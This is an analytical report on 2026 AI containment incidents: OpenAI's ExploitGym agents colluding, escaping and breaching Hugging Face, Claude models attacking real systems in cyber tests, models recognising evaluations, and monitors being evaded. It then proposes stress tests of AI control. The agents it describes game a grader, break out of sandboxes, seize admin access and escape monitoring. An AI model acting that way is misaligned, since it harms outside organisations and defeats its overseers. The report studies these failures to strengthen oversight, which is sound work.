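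The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. The table follows OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it on 26 August.

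| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet through the package service | One team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
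| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, closed the known weaknesses and resumed the evaluations |
| 8–13 July | Rebuilt the message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice the break-in |
| 19–21 July | Took administrator control of part of OpenAI's research network | Investigated a new alert, connected it to Hugging Face and disclosed the incident |

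METR (2026), investigating with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's customer data was not affected.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that an OpenAI model had solved.

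Most of the agents already had the string that counted as the answer. They had read public documents about ExploitGym and believed the grader would also check whether they had found it in the intended way, so they kept attacking. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Cyber capability was on the list, and ExploitGym existed to measure it, but the evaluation itself caused the harm. No malicious user took part, and the model responsible for most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The Chernobyl accident also began during a test of a safety provision. Testing a cyber-capable agent means letting it attack something, so the test can cause damage in a way that surveying how high the sea can rise near a coastal plant cannot.

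Some of the danger came from OpenAI's efforts to avoid underestimating its models. It removed the filters that would have blocked cyberattacks and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The longer an agent could reason, the more likely it was to join the message board. Pessimistic assumptions in a reactor's safety analysis do not make the analysis more dangerous, because the analyst only calculates the accident.

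The evaluation may also have missed what agents can do together. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the agents had shown they could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which closely resembles its definition of Critical capability. Yet it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High, and the prototype was of comparable scale. The two statements are compatible because, as OpenAI explained, the agents could do far more by pooling their work than any one of them could alone. A test that scores agents one at a time would not measure that. A few months earlier, Barrett and colleagues had found that Google DeepMind's safety case left out interactions between AI systems.

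### Which safeguards were running

OpenAI's customers use its models behind several layers of protection. Classifiers block dangerous cybersecurity tasks, standing instructions tell the model to stay within bounds, and in the coding product a second model can review risky actions before they happen. The July evaluations ran without any of these. The remaining protections were the sandbox, limits on network access, and security software that looked for unusual network activity.

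The company also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had focused them mostly on its staff's use of coding agents and less on research workloads such as training and evaluation. It now aims to monitor every workload in which a model is connected to tools.

OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the model which reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it checked. These results are encouraging but slightly overstate how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI had studied the incident and improved the monitor's ability to spot such behaviour before testing it. Similarly, if a nuclear regulator adds the last flood to the design basis, the new wall would have stopped that flood, but this does not show that it would stop a larger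 one.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June the security tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board, but the evaluation continued. Under OpenAI's new procedure, on-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

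### Misdirected attention or poor security?

OpenAI could have examined the danger before July, because a team there had seen the behaviour in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* recounts that METR published a report that month on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping from sandboxes. OpenAI had contributed models and internal information to that report. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has described a smaller case in which an error made a cyber test impossible to solve and the model tried to break into the institute's evaluation systems.

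It is harder to establish whether OpenAI's list of threats helped draw its attention away. OpenAI had put its strongest protections between a capable model and an outside user, where its threat scenarios placed the danger, and it treated evaluations as a source of information about that danger. The response to the July outage fits this pattern. After finding that agents had taken over a server, staff closed the holes and restarted the tests, which CSIS describes as simply patching the immediate vulnerabilities. They treated the incident as a software fault, and the company says nobody had yet understood what the message board meant for containment or alignment.

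A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had poor security. Many workloads shared one set of credentials, a service with undiscovered flaws stood between the sandboxes and the internet, and one team's warning did not reach another. A company with no list of dangerous capabilities could have made all of these mistakes. The lost warning resembles the Babcock & Wilcox memorandum before Three Mile Island, which was weak evidence for the attention claim for the same reason. OpenAI also judged where the risk lay when it chose which workloads to monitor, but nothing it has published connects that judgement to its framework's categories.

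The security failures explain how the agents got out, but not why the evaluation continued after 27 June. It may have continued because a cyber evaluation is supposed to produce attacks, so responders who traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym had a harmless-looking explanation for it. The same activity from an unknown source would presumably have alarmed them. If so, the warning signs were easier to dismiss because they came from a safety test. That would support a narrow version of the attention claim, in which a company relies on a test to watch for a danger and neglects the test itself.

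The published record is not enough to judge whether the list affected the attention of OpenAI's employees. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so what is known about the decisions in May and June comes from the company. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, to read the material. A critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, says that OpenAI's report contains almost nothing verbatim of what the models were thinking, and nothing of what its employees were thinking. Judging the list's effect would require seeing the employees' reasoning.

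### Slower training and wider monitoring

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype behind most of the attack. In August it slowed the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems (Reuters, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also reported that Anthropic saw no need for a pause of its own.

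By late October OpenAI had moved training and evaluation into environments cut off from the internet. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found escapes from strengthened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI resumed frontier training after improving its defences.

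Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks that stronger barriers alone are a "losing battle". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she says that agents will be much more capable in six months and will search just as hard for holes if their motives stay the same. OpenAI's plan covers motives as well. The company is changing how it trains models so that cheating and breaking out earn less reward, and it has set thresholds for intervening when such behaviour appears during training. It had found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems both increased over the training runs behind the prototype, and the training had sometimes rewarded them.

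### What the test designers assumed about isolation

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents, in which Claude models had gained access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and in September it added a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. As is normal in such tests, Claude's cyber safeguards were off.

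The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in the second. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

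The misconfiguration explains why Claude could reach real systems, but not why it attacked them. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. It had earlier told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later withdrew that statement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes the letter in a critic's list of complaints and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled it better.

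An incident at UK AISI is a useful comparison because the institute had deliberately given the model, Claude Mythos 5, internet access. It did this in all its cyber tests at the time, to match the tools an attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model took actions outside its task that affected real people and organisations.

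In each case, the evaluators relied on a different assumption about what would keep the test contained.

| Tests | What the designers assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | The package service would let agents install software without giving them the open internet | Agents found flaws in the service and went through it |
| The tests by Anthropic's partner | The tests had no internet connection | A misconfiguration had connected them |
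| UK AISI's cyber tests | An agent with internet access would keep to the targets in its task | In 9 of 43 runs, it did not |

The assumption mattered so much because the evaluators had removed other protections in reliance on it. If a sandbox is secure, a model without safeguards can do no harm inside it, so there is little reason to add a second barrier. At Three Mile Island, neither the relief valve nor its backup was classified as safety equipment, in each case because the other was there. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from one partner's tests, so they resemble a common-cause failure more than four independent ones.

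The designers could have prepared for an escape without predicting how it would happen, by asking what would still protect outsiders if the sandbox failed for any reason. UK AISI's remedies partly address this. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it tightened internet access, began to monitor tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. The institute was ready to resume most of its testing by the start of October.

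### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In February Anthropic published a rating of "very low" for the risk from misaligned models in important positions. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

The new report covers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It does not treat cyberattacks as a separate danger, but evidence from the cyber tests affected the misalignment rating because it was also relevant to misalignment.

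Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misalignment as eight claims, the seventh of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Collman and colleagues had criticised companies for not defending that assumption. Anthropic now states it explicitly, so reviewers can challenge it.

METR examined the case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and based on these, its monitoring seemed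 weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

Although METR agreed, it endorsed little of the argument. Its agreement rested on the model's limited capabilities and may not hold for the next model. Anthropic's report disclosed that its staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, though it removed none. METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the section on automated research, and reached a similar conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning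 threshold. Anthropic had judged that they had not, though it said it was less confident than before. Informed people can disagree about whether a model has crossed this threshold even though it is defined numerically, as a doubling in the speed of AI progress.

### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. UK AISI had tested this in Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The two results are not directly comparable, because a model can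 consider that it may be in a test without concluding that it is.

A good result on an alignment evaluation means that the model behaved well in the situations the testers set up. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model able to recognise evaluations could look harmless in them and act differently once in use. Take the worst case, a model that always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves in some fraction m of the situations it takes for real. Its chance of a perfect record is:

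P(no bad behaviour) = (1 − m)ⁿ

where n is the number of scenarios in which it does not suspect a test. Suppose that m is 5% and that the evaluation has 100 scenarios. If the model never suspects anything, n is 100 and it has a 0.6% chance of getting through without misbehaving. If it suspects a test in 96 of them, n is 4 and the chance is 81%.

Suppose a reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to be of this kind or to always behave well. A perfect record on the evaluation that the model never suspected should make the reader about 99% sure that it always behaves well. The same record on the evaluation it suspected 96 times should raise the reader's confidence only from 50% to 55%, which is almost no reassurance.

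Real models may be much less calculating than this one. Mythos 5.2 may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. If it suspects a test just as often in ordinary use, that suspicion might even make it behave well there. The 96% therefore does not show that its good results were false, but it does mean that testers need some other reason to believe them, such as evidence from inside the model or from its behaviour in real use.

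A model that recognises a test can hide its abilities, so test recognition weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. Because a model cannot display an ability it lacks, OpenAI's finding on Astra would stand even if Astra had recognised every test.

Suspicion of being tested can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the institute's test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning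 mentions a simulation. Evaluators might otherwise dismiss an attack in a test because the model thought it was harmless, but in July a model that thought so was attacking real people.

If pass results are weaker evidence of safety, developers have to depend more on monitoring models while the models work, as OpenAI has begun to do. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's December article, found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

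According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning cannot see steps the model doesn't write down.

In another test, UK AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes came to about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by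 itself.

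## Late 2026: How a stress test beyond the listed scenarios would work for AI

A developer that expects its monitors to miss some misbehaviour can work out in advance how long it would have to notice the misbehaviour and stop the model by other means. European reactor operators made a similar calculation after Fukushima by assuming that their generators had failed and working out how long the reactor fuel would stay undamaged. By December 2026, researchers had proposed related exercises for AI and governments had held a few, but no AI developer had published the results of a test like the nuclear one.

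### Bank tests, table-top exercises and plans on paper

The nearest working example comes from banking. In January 2024 the European Central Bank gave 109 banks a fictitious scenario in which all their preventive measures had failed and a cyberattack had severely damaged the databases of their core systems. According to the ECB (2024), the banks had to show how they would respond and recover, which included activating their crisis plans, working out which services would suffer, informing customers and the police, and operating while they restored their data. All of them answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. Supervisors also visited 28 of the banks, which had to carry out a real recovery of their computer systems. The ECB concluded that banks had plans but needed to improve them.

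Financial regulators are adding AI to their stress tests. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs urged them to start (Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount*, 2026). In October the G7 finance ministers discussed simulated AI attacks to prepare banks (Kommersant's *Страны G7 проведут ИИ-стресс-тесты для банков*, 2026). The Bank of England then announced that its 2027 resilience test would include threats from advanced AI (Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). These tests would show whether a bank could survive an attack that used an AI model, but not whether the model's developer could stop the attack.

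For AI incidents, the usual method is a table-top exercise, in which participants decide what they would do as organisers reveal an imaginary crisis. SecurityWeek reported that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held its first AI-incident exercise with industry, a four-hour session with more than 50 AI experts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a simulated White House committee facing an AI crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals exploited a fictional government-backed model.

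The exercises in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* were closer to the problem a developer faces. In April and June 2025, a year before the Hugging Face break-in, participants dealt with a simulated loss of control at an AI company. The institute found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. But a table-top exercise mainly tests decisions. A participant who decides to shut a system down does not usually have to prove that the shutdown works or show how long it takes.

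OpenAI also maintains an incident response plan, and when it accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting it might no longer hold. Those conditions would be a good starting point for a stress test. The published description of the plan includes no time limit for stopping a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls AI incident response in general "fragmented and sometimes improvised".

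More ambitious ideas have been proposed but not put into practice. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) borrows from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare without knowing exactly what will happen or when, though it concentrates on three scenarios. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), writing for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly.

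Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' policies implicitly assume that prevention will work. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for a library of scenarios. Each plan would state what triggers action, what the organisation would then do and what resources it has set aside. A company might forfeit a bond if it failed to act on its own trigger. The plans could reveal that two organisations were each waiting for the other to act, but they would still start from a list of scenarios.

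In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), Mehta adapts bank regulation to the models that developers use internally. Large banks must write "living wills", plans for closing down safely if they fail. Mehta wants equivalent shutdown plans for AI models, partly because writing one can reveal what depends on the model. Exercises would measure how quickly people assess a report, how long an intruder stays in the system and how many defenders adopt the remedy. Mehta also scores the damage that a misaligned model could do:

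score = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A powerful model in a perfect sandbox has a reach of 0, so its score is 0 however capable it is. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for powerful models, which makes some allowance for a broken sandbox. With invented values of 100 for compute, 1 for autonomy and 0.1 for the minimum reach, the score is 10. An analyst who assumed the sandbox had failed would instead use the model's reach outside it, which might be much higher.

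*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends another banking method, reverse stress testing, for AI agents, on the grounds that nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance. The analyst starts with a failed institution and works backwards to the conditions that could have caused the failure. The analyst still has to think of those causes, though, which the nuclear analysts did not have to do when they calculated coping times.

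None of these proposals follows the nuclear method closely. The ECB assumed that all prevention had failed at once, whereas the nuclear analysts removed protections one after another and recorded how much time remained at each stage. The procedure below adapts the nuclear method to AI. It is original to this report, and nobody has tried it.

### Taking protections away

Another assumption worth keeping from AFCN's Belgian specification is that the emergency measures operators use after losing their main protections are also "progressively defeated". A plan that depends on a spare pump therefore has to allow for that pump failing.

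Analysts at an AI company would begin with a system as it actually runs, in the least favourable state the company's rules permit. For a cyber evaluation, that might mean the strongest model, with its product safeguards off and the longest reasoning time, on a holiday weekend with one person on call. The analysts would then assume that one protection, such as the sandbox, has failed, without needing to explain how. They would record what the agent can now reach and what still blocks it.

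They then remove the monitor, the staff who would answer its alerts, and the command that stops the run. If the company cannot stop the model, its compute provider may be able to. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that compute providers can suspend the hardware a model needs. If protections share a weakness, such as relying on the same credentials, the analysis should assume they fail together.

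At each stage the analysts compare the coping time (here, the time until serious harm) with the time the company needs to respond:

margin = coping time − (time to notice + time to review + time to stop)

A cliff edge is a stage at which the margin collapses. The company loses only half an hour if reviewers take half an hour longer, but it may lose days if its only means of noticing the problem fails.

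The company then decides what to fix, starting with changes that improve the margin at many stages. A second monitor built like the first may miss the same things. Ee and colleagues advise using layers of defence that differ in design, which would favour something like an automatic limit on network traffic over a second monitor of the same kind.

Analysts can do most of this work at a desk. For timed drills, they could use a harmless program that imitates an escaping agent and measure how long staff take to find and stop it. They should not switch off real protections around a capable model, because that would recreate the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in. As in the ECB's test, every company could complete the desk analysis, and a sample of them could also run the drills.

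### Why this needs no complete list of causes

A monitor can stop working because of a software fault, an expired password, a model that has learned to avoid it, or something nobody has imagined. If the cause does no other damage, the company has the same amount of time to respond in every case, so one calculation of that time covers even the causes analysts did not foresee.

The company can't list everything that might cause a protection to fail, but it can count the protections because it installed them. With eight protections, there are 8 ways to lose one and 28 ways to lose two (8 × 7 ÷ 2), or 36 cases. There are only 255 ways to lose one or more (2⁸ − 1).

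This reasoning fails when the cause of a loss also does other damage. At Fukushima the water that stopped the generators also disabled the switchgear that workers needed to restore power. An agent that takes over the server running its monitor might also delete the logs that staff would use to trace it. Analysing shared weaknesses and pairs of losses reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it.

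An inventory of protections can also include some that don't work. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes failures that operators notice in everyday work from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre. A stop command that nobody has used for a year could have a hidden failure that a drill would find.

Protections that people rely on without realising it are harder to identify. Someone listing the protections in UK AISI's cyber tests might have included the institute's computers and staff but not the model's restraint, which sometimes failed. The control diagrams used in STPA could help analysts notice such gaps. Mylius suggests giving governments the loss scenarios that STPA produces, for use in response plans and exercises.

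### From 4.5 hours to minus 91

Suppose an agent on a developer's research network starts attacking an outside organisation. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. This example uses those two figures, and its other numbers are invented.

| | Activity is monitored | Activity is not monitored | Where the number comes from |
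|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 0.5 hours | 96 hours, when an outsider reports it | OpenAI's target for the first, invented for the second |
| Time to review | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | OpenAI's procedure |
| Time to stop the system | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | Invented |
| Total response time | 1.5 hours | 97 hours | Calculated |
| Time until serious harm | 6 hours | 6 hours | Invented |
| Margin | 4.5 hours | −91 hours | Calculated |

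The cliff edge is the limit of the monitor's coverage. The agent, the staff and the stop procedure are the same in both cases, but the margin falls by 95.5 hours when the activity starts outside that coverage. Even if the staff reviewed the outsider's report and stopped the agent instantly, they would be 90 hours too late.

The hypothetical 96 hours is within the range of recent experience. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on the 16th, three to eight days after the agents broke in. OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own alert at least three days later.

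The 4.5-hour margin is optimistic. OpenAI's first half-hour starts when monitoring detects the activity, not when the activity begins, and both half-hours are targets, not measured results. The margin would be −0.5 hours if the agent had been working for 5 hours before the monitor detected anything, or if detection were immediate but serious harm took only 1 hour.

The calculation still helps set priorities. In this example, the developer should extend its monitoring before speeding up reviews. OpenAI has done much of this since July. In August it required monitoring for all use of Astra with tools, and for evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involved tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Stress testers could next examine weaker models with tools, especially in large groups, because the July agents achieved much more together than any could alone.

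A developer could also lengthen the 6 hours, for example by letting research systems contact only a few approved addresses. Without monitoring, that restriction would have to hold the agent back for 97 hours just to bring the margin to zero. The restriction would still be useful because it would not depend on anyone noticing the attack.

### Objections

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, accepts that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. A stress test cannot create more time, but a company that finds a negative margin knows not to rely on its staff in that situation. For accidents between fast-moving AI systems, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash or the systems that shut down a reactor. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the AI system disconnected.

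A model that resists control is a harder case. Gruetzemacher warns that it might hide dormant copies of itself on other people's devices and restart them after the emergency measures end. The 30 minutes allowed for stopping the agent in the example would be far too short, because the company would also have to find the copies. Gruetzemacher separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and argues for strengthening infrastructure now to make recovery possible in some of the latter.

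MIRI's reliability engineer mostly doubts that anyone could limit the damage from a hostile superintelligence and concludes that people should avoid building one. This objection is correct for a system that can defeat any protection when it chooses. For such a system, the coping time would mean little, and a developer should not use a favourable result to justify going ahead.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) notes that releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies, and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. The developer therefore has to do its analysis before release. A stress test can still be useful to everyone else. The report estimates that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. When a dangerous ability first appears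 in a closed model, defenders have roughly that long before anyone can download it. If hospitals needed 18 months to repair the software it threatens, they would finish 6 to 15 months too late.

Another complaint is that the method ignores probabilities, so a company could spend heavily on a failure that will never happen. MIRI's engineer notes that reliability engineers usually have years of data, while AI developers have benchmarks. For some decisions, a break-even calculation is enough:

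break-even probability = annual cost of the fix ÷ cost of the harm it would prevent

If extra monitoring costs $10 million a year and would prevent a $1 billion loss, it pays for itself when the annual chance of that loss is above 1%. People may agree that the chance is above or below 1% even if they cannot agree on a figure. To estimate the costs, Carpenter (2026) suggests in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has done for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Break-even calculations do not help much when the harm is human extinction, because almost any precaution then appears worthwhile.

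The work can also grow without limit, since an analyst can always assume one more failure. Assuming that every protection fails teaches nothing new, because the result is already known to be a disaster. European regulators kept their task manageable by concentrating on two losses, electricity and the heat sink. An AI test could cover the loss of each protection, each pair of protections, and any larger group with a shared weakness. Analysts would stop adding failures to a case once another would not change which fix they recommend. With eight protections and two days of work per case, the 36 single and paired losses would take one person about 14 working weeks. The fixes would cost more than the analysis. OpenAI, for example, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its systems.

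The best-supported objection is that a stress test can itself become a fixed list. The American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing* warns that banks may prepare for the official scenario instead of a wider range of risks. When American banks all passed again in June 2026, *Stress testing the stress tests* (Vigna, 2026) asked whether the tests were stressful enough. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which financed much of the American mortgage market, passed their regulator's stress test before the government had to rescue them in 2008.

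An AI stress test could go the same way. Developers might build excellent backups for the eight protections on the official inventory and neglect a ninth that it omits. Governments could also come to value the exercise more than its findings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already assesses preparedness partly by whether anyone has held an emergency exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, although it also looks for reviews and improvements after incidents. Mehta similarly worries about borrowing the ratios and tiers of bank regulation without the conditions that make them work.

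Reviewers could change the combinations every year, keep some of them secret until the test, and include any protection that failed in a recent incident. They could also publish each company's margin instead of a pass mark, since companies with margins of 4.5 hours and 5 minutes would both pass. These changes would not guarantee that the inventory is complete, so the test should supplement the threat scenarios and capability evaluations.

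### Where the method fits and who should run it

The method works best for harm that develops over hours or days, through a system that someone can switch off. Examples include agents running on a developer's own network, criminals using a model that the developer hosts, and bad behaviour in a popular product. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, analysts could have assumed that the launch tests had missed something harmful, without knowing what, and asked how OpenAI would find out and how fast it could withdraw the update. OpenAI began the withdrawal three to four days after the release.

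The method suits biological weapons less well. A developer may be able to close a user's account within minutes, but the user keeps any instructions the model has already given. Other organisations run the later protections, such as DNA suppliers' checks on orders, so a test that covered only the developer would miss most of the remaining coping time. The method is of little use against what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI over many years and lose the ability to manage without it, because there is no clear moment from which to measure coping time.

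The European nuclear tests divided the work between regulators, operators and foreign reviewers. AFCN's plan called for review teams of seven, with two permanent members on each to keep the reviews consistent. Reviewers did not take part in reviews of their own country's plants. The results were to be public unless publication would harm security or other interests.

An AI version could divide the work in much the same way. A government body would choose which protections to remove, the developer would calculate the margins, and outsiders would check them. Mengesha suggests an independent panel with rotating members for the registry of scenarios, and such a panel could also set the combinations for a stress test. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would place independent examiners inside AI companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear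 plants. Examiners could see whether a shutdown procedure works in routine operation, which is difficult to judge from documents. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends that banks and their supervisors run separate stress tests at the same time, and a government institute could repeat part of a developer's analysis with its own assumptions.

Mehta points out that neither of the US agencies suggested for the job can force developers to report AI incidents. A reporting deadline would also need to fit within the coping time. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give a developer at most 24 hours to notify the government after discovering an incident. In the example above, serious harm takes 6 hours, so a notice sent at the deadline could arrive too late for the government to help.

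Reviewers must also be willing to publish bad results. Judge explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that American regulators could test banks rigorously in 2009 because Congress had already provided $700 billion that the Treasury could use to rescue banks that failed. Regulators are reluctant to expose a weakness they cannot contain. An AI regulator would need something to offer a company with a negative margin, such as access to secure computing facilities while it made repairs. The regulator might also delay publishing the location of an unmonitored system until the company had fixed it, to avoid helping attackers.

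Government institutes that test dangerous models should take the stress test too. UK AISI's agents affected real people during an evaluation, so the institute needs to know its own coping times as much as any company does.
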